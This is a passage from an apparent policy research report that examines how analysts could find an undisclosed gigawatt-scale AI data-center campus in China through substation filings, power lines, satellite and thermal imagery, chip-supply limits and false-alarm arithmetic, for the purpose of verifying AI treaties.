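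The lines are harder to disguise. 火山云（大同）科技有限公司's *火山云太行算力中心项目二期扩容220kV输变电工程* (2026) describes 21.5 km of line for a new substation at the Taihang computing center, also in the Datong area. The tower foundations cover about seven times as much land as the substation. At one tower every 300 to 400 meters, the line would have 54 to 72 towers, and an analyst could follow them in satellite images to an otherwise plain building. The builder could bury the last stretch, but the trench would stay visible for a while.

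### Public reports on individual substations

An analyst may not need to search images, because a new 220 kV substation in China needs an environmental report and local governments post many of these online. One covers the substation for the first phase of Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab. 远景（乌兰察布）科技开发有限公司's *远景乌兰察布零碳人工智能算力产业园项目一期配套220kV变电站工程* (2025) names the owner, identifies the site as one for AI computing in its title, and gives the substation's coordinates to a thousandth of an arc second, or about three centimeters. It is dated December 2025, eight months before the campus opened.

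The Taihang document may be even more useful because it points to a large site that is much less publicized than those in Ulanqab. The owner's name suggests the site belongs to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The document describes a second-phase substation as well as the new one, and gives coordinates for the new one and both ends of its lines. If each substation could supply as much power as Chindata's, the center could draw about 700 MW. That figure is a guess until someone checks the transformers' ratings, but it comes from one public document and no electricity statistics.

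These reports do not always indicate an AI site. Huawei's cloud business filed one for a 220 kV substation at its data center in Gui'an, in southwestern China (华为云计算技术有限公司's *贵安华为云数据中心AZ3马场区域一期项目220kV变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (2025)), but so did China Construction Bank for its own data center in the same district. A bank's computers mostly process payments and records. The two substations could look identical, so an analyst would need the owner's name to tell them apart.

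Officials can also remove details before publication. The public copy of the Zhonglian document leaves the coordinates blank, although it still names the township and the data-center base. For a secret national project, the government could withhold the whole document. The method therefore works best for campuses that their owners are not trying to hide, and these include every large Chinese campus that outsiders currently follow.

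Grid companies have a complete list of customers connected at 220 kV or above, which would be more useful than any collection of documents. Scher and colleagues name power-consumption monitoring as one way to locate AI chips under their proposed treaty. A country that agreed to such monitoring could start by sharing the list. Inspectors would then need to ask only what each customer did with the power, without having to search for the customers first.

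### Whether grid works give the earlier warning

In China, connecting a data center to the high-voltage grid can take much longer than building it. Wang Zesen, a researcher at State Grid's branch in northern Hebei, told Yicai Global that connecting to a substation of 220 kV or above takes "at least three to five years" even in the fastest case. Caixin Global reports that a data center in China usually takes 6 to 12 months to build, and that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. If Wang's figure applied everywhere, grid work would begin years before land was cleared for the campus.

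Other evidence suggests that some of the work goes much faster.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Connection at 220 kV or above, according to Wang | At least 3–5 years |
| Envision's substation, from environmental report to opening of the campus | 8 months |
| Construction of Zhonglian's substation, as planned | 6 months |
| Construction of an ordinary Chinese data center | 6–12 months |
| Delivery of a modular data center in Ulanqab | 100 days |

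These figures probably measure different things. Wang's three to five years must include planning and approvals, and perhaps new lines and substations elsewhere on the grid. Zhonglian's six months cover only construction on the customer's land. Envision's eight months are counted from when the environmental report was ready, but the report's project code begins with 2501, which indicates that officials registered the project in January 2025, 19 months before the campus opened.

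A developer can also begin with a temporary connection. The Taihang center's long line will run to a 500 kV substation that has not been built yet. Until it is, the plan is to tap an existing 220 kV line, which takes only half a kilometer of new line. The center can therefore start using its new substation well before the grid company finishes the permanent supply, and an analyst who waited for the 500 kV substation would detect the center late.

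Grid construction gives a long warning only where the grid company has to build a new hub. At Huangheshao, the substation opened before its lines to the data centers were in service, so the announcement revealed up to 1,658 MW of computing load that the hub could not yet serve. Some of those data centers may already be running on other connections. The warning applied to an area rather than one customer, but an analyst could then watch eastern Hohhot for new 220 kV lines.

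For an ordinary campus, the customer's substation gives little extra warning. VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab took about a year from land clearing to operation, longer than the eight months between Envision's environmental report and its opening. Satellite images could have shown the cleared land first, but not its owner or purpose. For a modular campus, the substation would give the earlier warning, because six months of electrical work would have to begin about three months before the first modules arrived.

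A builder could avoid most of this work, and the warning it gives observers, by taking over a large industrial site's existing grid connection or using spare capacity at a substation built for an earlier data center. Long waits for new connections make such sites more attractive, so the campuses that most need to be built quickly may also have the least visible grid construction.

### Wind and solar farms with their own lines

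China now encourages some wind and solar farms to supply large users over dedicated lines, an arrangement called direct green-power connection. Following these lines would seem to let an analyst match each plant with its customer.

The national notice that introduced the model in 2025 allowed a farm to supply one user. The user must consume at least 60% of the farm's available output, and that electricity must cover at least 30% of the user's demand, rising to 35% by 2030. In 2026 the government extended the model to several users. Tang (2026) reports in *Green Power Goes Direct to Multiple Users* that grid-connected projects may send no more than 20% of their output to the public grid, and that computing sites are among those with priority.

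More such projects are likely. The renewable energy plan for 2026–2030 is the first to require developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

Direct supply to data centers is still small. Caixin's *As Renewable Power Goes Unused, China to Expand Direct Plant-User Model* (2026) reports 99 approved projects of all kinds in April 2026, with 34.1 GW of capacity. 人民日报海外版 reported that local governments had approved 12 for computing sites, just over a tenth of the total, by the end of September. If those 12 were of average size, they would have about 4.1 GW of wind and solar capacity. Chinese wind and solar farms averaged 16% of rated capacity in 2025, so the 12 projects would supply about 0.7 GW on average, less than a single gigawatt campus would use at full load.

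Two working projects show why a farm's size is a poor guide to the load it serves.

| Project | Wind and solar capacity (MW) | Data centers' average demand (MW) | Capacity divided by demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongjin, Ulanqab | 300 | 250 | 1.2 |
| China Mobile and others, Zhongwei | 2,000 | 261 | 7.7 |

The Zhongjin project was the first of its kind for a data center in China when it opened in July 2025. Its farms and data center are in different districts of Ulanqab, according to 内蒙古太阳能行业协会's *45MW/180MWh!全国首个数据中心源网荷储一体化绿电直供项目投运* (2025). *内蒙古首个!乌兰察布数据中心源网荷储一体化项目正式投运* (2025), from the trade site 碳索储能网, puts annual demand at 2.19 TWh, of which the farms should supply 0.85 TWh (39%) and the grid the rest.

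In Zhongwei, in the northwestern region of Ningxia, a 500 MW solar farm began supplying a China Mobile data center in May 2026. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) describes a 1.5 GW wind farm under construction about 40 km to the south. Together the farms are meant to cover 2.29 TWh a year of demand from current and future data centers. An analyst who knew only the farms' combined capacity of 2 GW and applied the Zhongjin ratio would infer a load of about 1.7 GW, more than six times the average load implied by 2.29 TWh a year.

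The customer at the end of the line may not be a data center either. A 2 GW solar farm in Shandong, spread over 30 square kilometers of salt flats, supplies a refinery that makes alumina, the raw material for aluminum, according to an article on the National Bureau of Statistics' website. About nine in ten approved direct-supply projects serve something other than computing.

A gigawatt campus with direct supply would also still need a strong grid connection. Inner Mongolia's rules for multi-user projects, issued in September 2026, allow projects with no link to the public grid, but a gigawatt campus could hardly run that way on wind and solar power. Zhongjin's batteries store 180 megawatt-hours, enough to run its data center at average demand for 43 minutes. A gigawatt campus would need 12,000 megawatt-hours to get through a windless 12-hour night. In practice it would connect to the grid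 through a substation that analysts could look for.

The multi-user model makes the line less informative. Under Inner Mongolia's rules, the farms' power goes through a single line to a collecting station, and separate lines then run to each user. An analyst who followed the first line would reach a station with several customers, much like an ordinary substation. Tracing the lines from there to each customer is still far easier than searching a province.

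Statistics could also become less reliable. A grid-connected project pays for electricity as a single customer at the point where it meets the public grid, so its purchases exclude the farms' output. For Zhongjin, a count based on grid purchases would miss 39% of the data center's consumption. Inner Mongolia requires the grid company to meter every generator and user inside a project, so the full figure exists, but outsiders would see it only if officials included it in their totals.

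But direct supply adds paperwork. Developers in Inner Mongolia must give officials the coordinates of their wind and solar sites and obtain opinions from several departments, including the military. A project that connects at 220 kV, as a gigawatt campus would, also needs a special safety review. Some of these documents are public. In Datong, for example, a company filed an environmental report in June 2026 for the lines and collecting station of a planned green-power park.

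Envision's campus could become the largest test of direct supply. 何 (2026), in *全球首套一体化800V高压直流系统实现AI数据中心商业化运行*, gives its planned capacity as 3 GW, up from 2 GW in earlier reports, and says direct green power will eventually provide more than 80% of its electricity. At full load, 80% would be 21 TWh a year. That would take about 7 GW of farms if they produced as much per gigawatt as Zhongjin's, or 14 GW if they produced only as much as the Shandong solar farm. Either figure is a large share of the 34.1 GW in all direct-supply projects approved as of April, so the farms would be hard to overlook.

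The wind and solar farms would not give early warning, however. Inner Mongolia approves the farms in a multi-user project only after construction has begun on the new load they will serve and officials have recorded actual spending on it. By the time a farm appears in satellite images, work on the campus should already be visible too.

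## Would a search of the whole country find an unannounced campus?

Analysts have followed several Chinese campuses closely, but in nearly every case the owner or a local government had announced the project first. If a government kept a campus secret, analysts would have to pick it out from everything else China has built in recent years.

### How analysts learn of a site

Epoch AI usually hears about a data center before looking for it. Its leads come from news reports, company announcements, social media, other organizations' databases and its own earlier list of chip clusters. The data provider Aterio, for example, had reported Crusoe's Goodnight site. If the researchers know only the city or county and cannot find the site in satellite images, they use AI tools to look for a document with a more precise address.

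The search that found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi covered one county of about 2,000 square kilometers, and the researchers knew what to look for. China is almost 5,000 times as large, and a secret campus might not resemble any known one.

Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database. It expects this to be rarer among large sites, because they matter more and are harder to overlook. That is reasonable for commercial projects, but officials would try to suppress reports of a secret government site, even if it were just as large.

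### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). It reached this figure by comparing the capacity at the listed sites with the estimated capacity of all AI chips sold.

Most of the other 54% is probably not secret. With some exceptions, the database leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also prioritizes large sites, and the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a lot of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten earlier reported that Epoch AI had identified sites housing only 15% of the world's leading AI chips. That figure and the current 46% measure slightly different things, but much of the increase probably came from researchers adding sites that nobody had been hiding.

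The coverage figure is also too imprecise to reveal a hidden campus. A campus with 1 GW of IT power and the same chips as VNET's Ulanqab site would have about 560,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips. If each of those counts as one H100, removing the campus from the total would raise coverage from 46% to about 47%, a change much smaller than the width of the 30–79% range.

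Coverage of China is probably well below the world average. The official total for September 2026 equals about 2.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's estimates for the campuses at Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei add up to about 260,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the official total. SemiAnalysis tracks many more Chinese sites, but a list of 1,000 known data centers does not show how many the firm has missed.

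### Mapping a whole country from satellite images

Researchers have already used satellite images to search all of China for other kinds of infrastructure. Xinhua's *AI model identifies China's wind, solar energy inventory* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* by a team from Peking University and Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy. The team used an AI model to map 319,972 solar power facilities and 91,609 wind turbines in 1,915 Chinese counties. The images took up 7.56 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

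*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide, using images from the second quarter of 2024. It also estimated when each one was built, going back to October 2017. A search for AI campuses could use the same kind of dating to exclude anything built before the AI boom.

The amount of imagery is therefore not a serious obstacle, but finding a secret campus is harder than mapping solar farms. Solar farms look much alike, there are hundreds of thousands of them to learn from, and a map that misses 5% of them is still useful. There are few examples of campuses to learn from, and missing one site could make the search pointless. The search also has to be faster than the *Nature* map, which shows China as it was in 2022, four years before publication. A builder can finish a campus in much less time than that.

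*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven AI models recognize data centers in free satellite images. The images showed infrastructure around the world, and each covered a square 600 meters wide at 10-meter resolution. The best model scored 77.6% on data centers, behind only airports and train stations. This F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the data centers and is usually right when it labels a site as one.

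The result is encouraging because the images were far less sharp than those analysts buy to count cooling units. When Guthrie and colleagues cut the training images by 70%, the best model's average score across ten kinds of infrastructure fell only from 57.9% to 52.5%.

But every image in the test was centered on a known piece of infrastructure, such as an airport, a power plant or a wastewater plant. The test did not measure how often the model would mistake an ordinary factory or warehouse for a data center, and a national search would cover a great many of them. The researchers also did not test a model on a continent missing from its training data, so a model trained mostly on American campuses might do worse in China.

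If a tenth of the test images showed data centers, about average for ten categories, and the model did equally well on both parts of its score, it would have wrongly labeled roughly 2.5% of the other images as data centers.

That rate would be unworkable for searching the whole country square by square. China covers about 27 million of these squares, and wrongly flagging even 2% of them would produce more than 500,000 false alarms. To produce only 100, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about four squares per million. Analysts would have to narrow the search first, for instance to large sites where construction began recently.

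*Weakly Supervised Spatio-Temporal Candidate Discovery of Dairy Farm Sites* (2026) describes a search for dairy farms in which a model selected 535 of 26,722 squares of land (2%) and grouped them into 71 candidate sites. Of these, 46 were within a kilometer of a mapped farm, but only 19 were within 500 meters. There were 2,117 mapped farms, so the model missed most of them, and some candidates may have been near a farm by chance. If there had been three targets instead of 2,117, nearly all the candidates would have been wrong.

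Analysts can remove some kinds of mistakes by giving a model more examples. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a search for poultry barns in which the first model kept flagging solar farms, which are also long and arranged in rows. Its training images dated from 2014–2016, when there were far fewer solar farms. The researchers added recent solar farms as examples of what to ignore. The model also flagged isolated stores, stretches of freeway and some pig farms. A search for AI campuses would probably need similar corrections for warehouses and chip factories.

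### False alarms in a search for three campuses

Suppose China has 5,000 large industrial sites built in the last three years, and three of them are hidden gigawatt campuses. A detector that catches 95% of such campuses and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites would flag, on average, 2.85 of the campuses and about 100 ordinary sites. A flagged site would therefore have less than a 3% chance of being a hidden campus.

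A second check on the flagged sites would help a great deal. It could be a thermal image, an estimate of the substation's size or a search for signs of nighttime activity. The table assumes that this check confirms 90% of real campuses and wrongly confirms 5% of ordinary sites. The last row assumes that 20 of the 100 false alarms are factories so similar to data centers that the check confirms 90% of them too.

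| Stage of the search | Hidden campuses still on the list | Other sites still on the list | Chance that a listed site is a hidden campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 2.85 | 100 | 3% |
| With an independent second check | 2.6 | 5 | 34% |
| With a second check that 20 factories tend to pass | 2.6 | 22 | 10% |

The second row is too optimistic because it was calculated as if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. A chip factory that the first detector wrongly flags because of its cooling towers also gives off heat, has a large substation and runs all night, so it would probably pass any of the suggested second checks. Two checks work best together when passing one doesn't make an ordinary site more likely to pass the other.

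Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records because a data center that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other. But outsiders cannot get the electricity records without the utility's help.

A second check also raises the chance of missing a real campus. The first detector alone has a 14% chance of missing at least one of the three, and this rises to 37% if analysts discard every site that fails the second check. They would do better to use the check to decide which sites to examine first. At an hour per site, one person could examine sharp images of all 103 flagged sites in about 13 working days.

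False alarms would therefore be manageable in a search of 5,000 sites if the detector caught 95% of hidden campuses. Nobody has measured the detection rate for campuses whose builders tried to hide them.

### How many sites resemble a gigawatt campus

Ordinary data centers would be the most obvious false alarms, because even a detector that recognized data centers perfectly would flag them. Hanso reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, along with 60 centers specifically for AI. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-linked research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024.

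Analysts could rule out most Chinese data centers by size. Those that SemiAnalysis tracks have an average capacity of about 24 MW, so a gigawatt campus would be some 40 times as large. Analysts could also remove sites that are already on a public list, but they would then miss a secret campus that a government had built next to a known one or as an unannounced extension of it.

Few industrial sites use a gigawatt. Aluminum smelters are the best-known examples, and the Chinese government caps their total capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year. At 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, producing that much metal takes about 608 TWh a year, or a steady 69 GW. China could therefore have at most 69 smelters that use a gigawatt or more, and probably has fewer, because some use several gigawatts and others much less than one.

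Scher and colleagues also compare AI data centers' power needs with those of desalination plants. The largest steel and chemical works may use nearly as much power as AI data centers. Cryptocurrency mines are usually smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, none of them above about 500 MW.

China probably has fewer than 300 sites that each use a gigawatt, because 300 would use a quarter of the country's electricity. Even if there were 300, and analysts could identify them from their power lines and substations, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of them would raise only six false alarms. A gigawatt campus is therefore much easier to find than a 10 MW data center, which resembles thousands of other buildings.

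Free satellite images would not be enough to pick out the right substations. The best models in the test by Guthrie and colleagues scored only 38.8% on transmission substations and 33% on distribution substations, which serve local customers. The scores were low partly because the two kinds look nearly identical at 10-meter resolution and the labels were unreliable. The models might do better if they didn't have to tell the two kinds apart, but judging a substation's size would still require sharper images.

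### Heat as a second check

A thermal image can help distinguish a working data center from a warehouse or an unfinished building, but only if it is sharp enough to separate the cooling equipment from the roof. According to SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space*, other commercially available thermal images, such as those from the American Landsat satellites, have a resolution of about 100 meters. SatVu, the British company that operates HotSat-2, offers images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. About 800 SatVu pixels fit into one Landsat pixel, and a large cooling-tower fan would be one or two SatVu pixels wide.

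In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company said the image showed cooling systems, substations and other heavily used equipment, and described the activity as "near-real-time". But the image was probably about two years old, because the company's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023 (ESA, *About HotSat-1*) and HotSat-2 was not yet in orbit. Thermal images have since become easier to buy. UP42's catalog page, *SatVu*, lists images taken since 2026, offers new ones to order and shows an example of a data center in Abilene.

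Rockdale and Abilene were both well-known sites, so the images show that the satellites can examine a known data center, but not whether they can find an unknown one. The satellites would suit the second stage of a search, when analysts have about 100 places to check. Even then, heat alone wouldn't distinguish a bitcoin mine like Rockdale from an AI data center, because bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

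*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking at how a site's temperature changes over the day. A data center's chips and cooling run continuously, so its temperature may stay within a narrow range, while a warehouse roof heats up in the sun and cools at night. Thermal images taken at noon and before dawn could rule out many buildings that look like data centers in ordinary photographs, but would be less useful for ruling out factories that run around the clock.

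Some cooling methods also make a site look cooler than its power use would suggest. Air-cooled chillers have warm metal surfaces that a thermal camera can detect, but cooling towers rely on evaporation, so their surfaces can stay fairly cool even while removing hundreds of megawatts of heat. A faint thermal signal is therefore weak evidence that a site is idle.

### China's chip supply as a limit

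The number of AI chips in China limits how many gigawatt campuses the country could fill, wherever those campuses are. Filling 1 GW of IT power would take about 560,000 H100-equivalents with VNET's chips, 840,000 with the mix of chips that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes, or only 190,000 with the H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus.

The table divides three estimates of China's chips by these amounts. The smallest comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China. The other two are China's official total for September 2026 and that total's growth over the previous year, both converted into H100s.

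| Estimate | H100-equivalents (millions) | Campuses with VNET's chips | Campuses with Omaha's chips | Campuses with H20 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's total | 1.1 | 2 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Official total, September 2026 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 14 |
| Growth in the official total over a year | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 8 |

These are upper limits, because they are calculated as if every chip in the country were in a gigawatt campus. The limit is highest for the weakest chips, which provide much less computing per gigawatt. Fourteen campuses full of H20s would have no more computing capacity than about five with VNET's chips.

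A single hidden campus with VNET's chips would take about a fifth of China's official total, or half of the smaller estimate. Diverting that many chips would be hard to keep secret from the country's own AI companies, which are competing for them. Three hidden campuses would take almost two-thirds of the official total and more than the smaller estimate allows for the whole country. The three campuses in the earlier example are therefore close to the most that China could fill, and one is more plausible. If one of the 5,000 sites were a hidden campus, a site that passed both independent checks would have about a 15% chance of being it, compared with 34% of being a hidden campus if there were three.

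Unrecorded chips could raise the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide may remain untraced even after a thorough search for their owners, and they use this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW, so a government could fill a gigawatt campus with untraced chips only by collecting most of the world's supply of them.

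The other possibility is secret production, though Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory could not make leading AI chips today because such factories are too large and complex. But a known Chinese factory might make more chips than it reports. Scher and colleagues suggest checking manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years, since even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to open those records to foreigners without an agreement.

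The limit is also rising quickly. Another year of growth at the latest rate would bring China's official total to about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for eleven campuses with VNET's chips. Newer chips that do more computing per watt would reduce the number of campuses.

Chip supply also affects how much an analyst can learn from a search that finds nothing. Suppose the chip figures and other evidence suggest a 10% chance that China has one hidden gigawatt campus, and analysts then search the country using both checks, examine every site that passes and find no campus. If the search would have caught a real one 86% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.6%. If the builder's precautions had lowered the catch rate to 50%, it would fall only to about 5%. The search would be useful evidence in either case, but its value depends mainly on how often it would catch a concealed campus, which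 is the least certain number in the calculation.

### Spreading the chips over smaller sites

A government worried about detection could divide the chips among smaller data centers instead of building a gigawatt campus. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. The paper expects such methods to improve, and argues that a determined state could afford to divide a training run among many sites even if this added 30% to its cost.

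Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings. The table follows the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Factories and very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
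| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of all commercial buildings |

Power monitoring becomes less useful as data centers get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Many other customers also use power steadily, including millions of businesses at the smallest size. A utility looking for unusual loads could make a manageable list at 10 MW but not at 100 kW. Small sites can also generate their own power.

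Splitting a gigawatt into 10 MW sites would require 100 of them, each with its own staff, buildings and power supply. If analysts had a 5% chance of finding each site, independent of the others, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. But they would probably take it for an ordinary small data center and have no reason to suspect that the other 99 existed.

Spreading the chips across many sites would also make them less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips. A dispersed network could still run small experiments and answer users' questions with little loss, because that work needs much less coordination.

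Unusual locations would add fewer possibilities to the search. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers a seabed data center less likely than one underground or in a disguised building on land.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, which would avoid the problem of finding small sites. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that AI needs, and a record of where each chip goes is equally useful for a site with 5,000 chips and one with 500,000. Tracking chips would require cooperation from the manufacturers and from the governments that host them, including China's.

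*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Three of its six proposed methods rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. A hundred small sites might involve at least as many people as one large campus, though each person would know less about the whole project.
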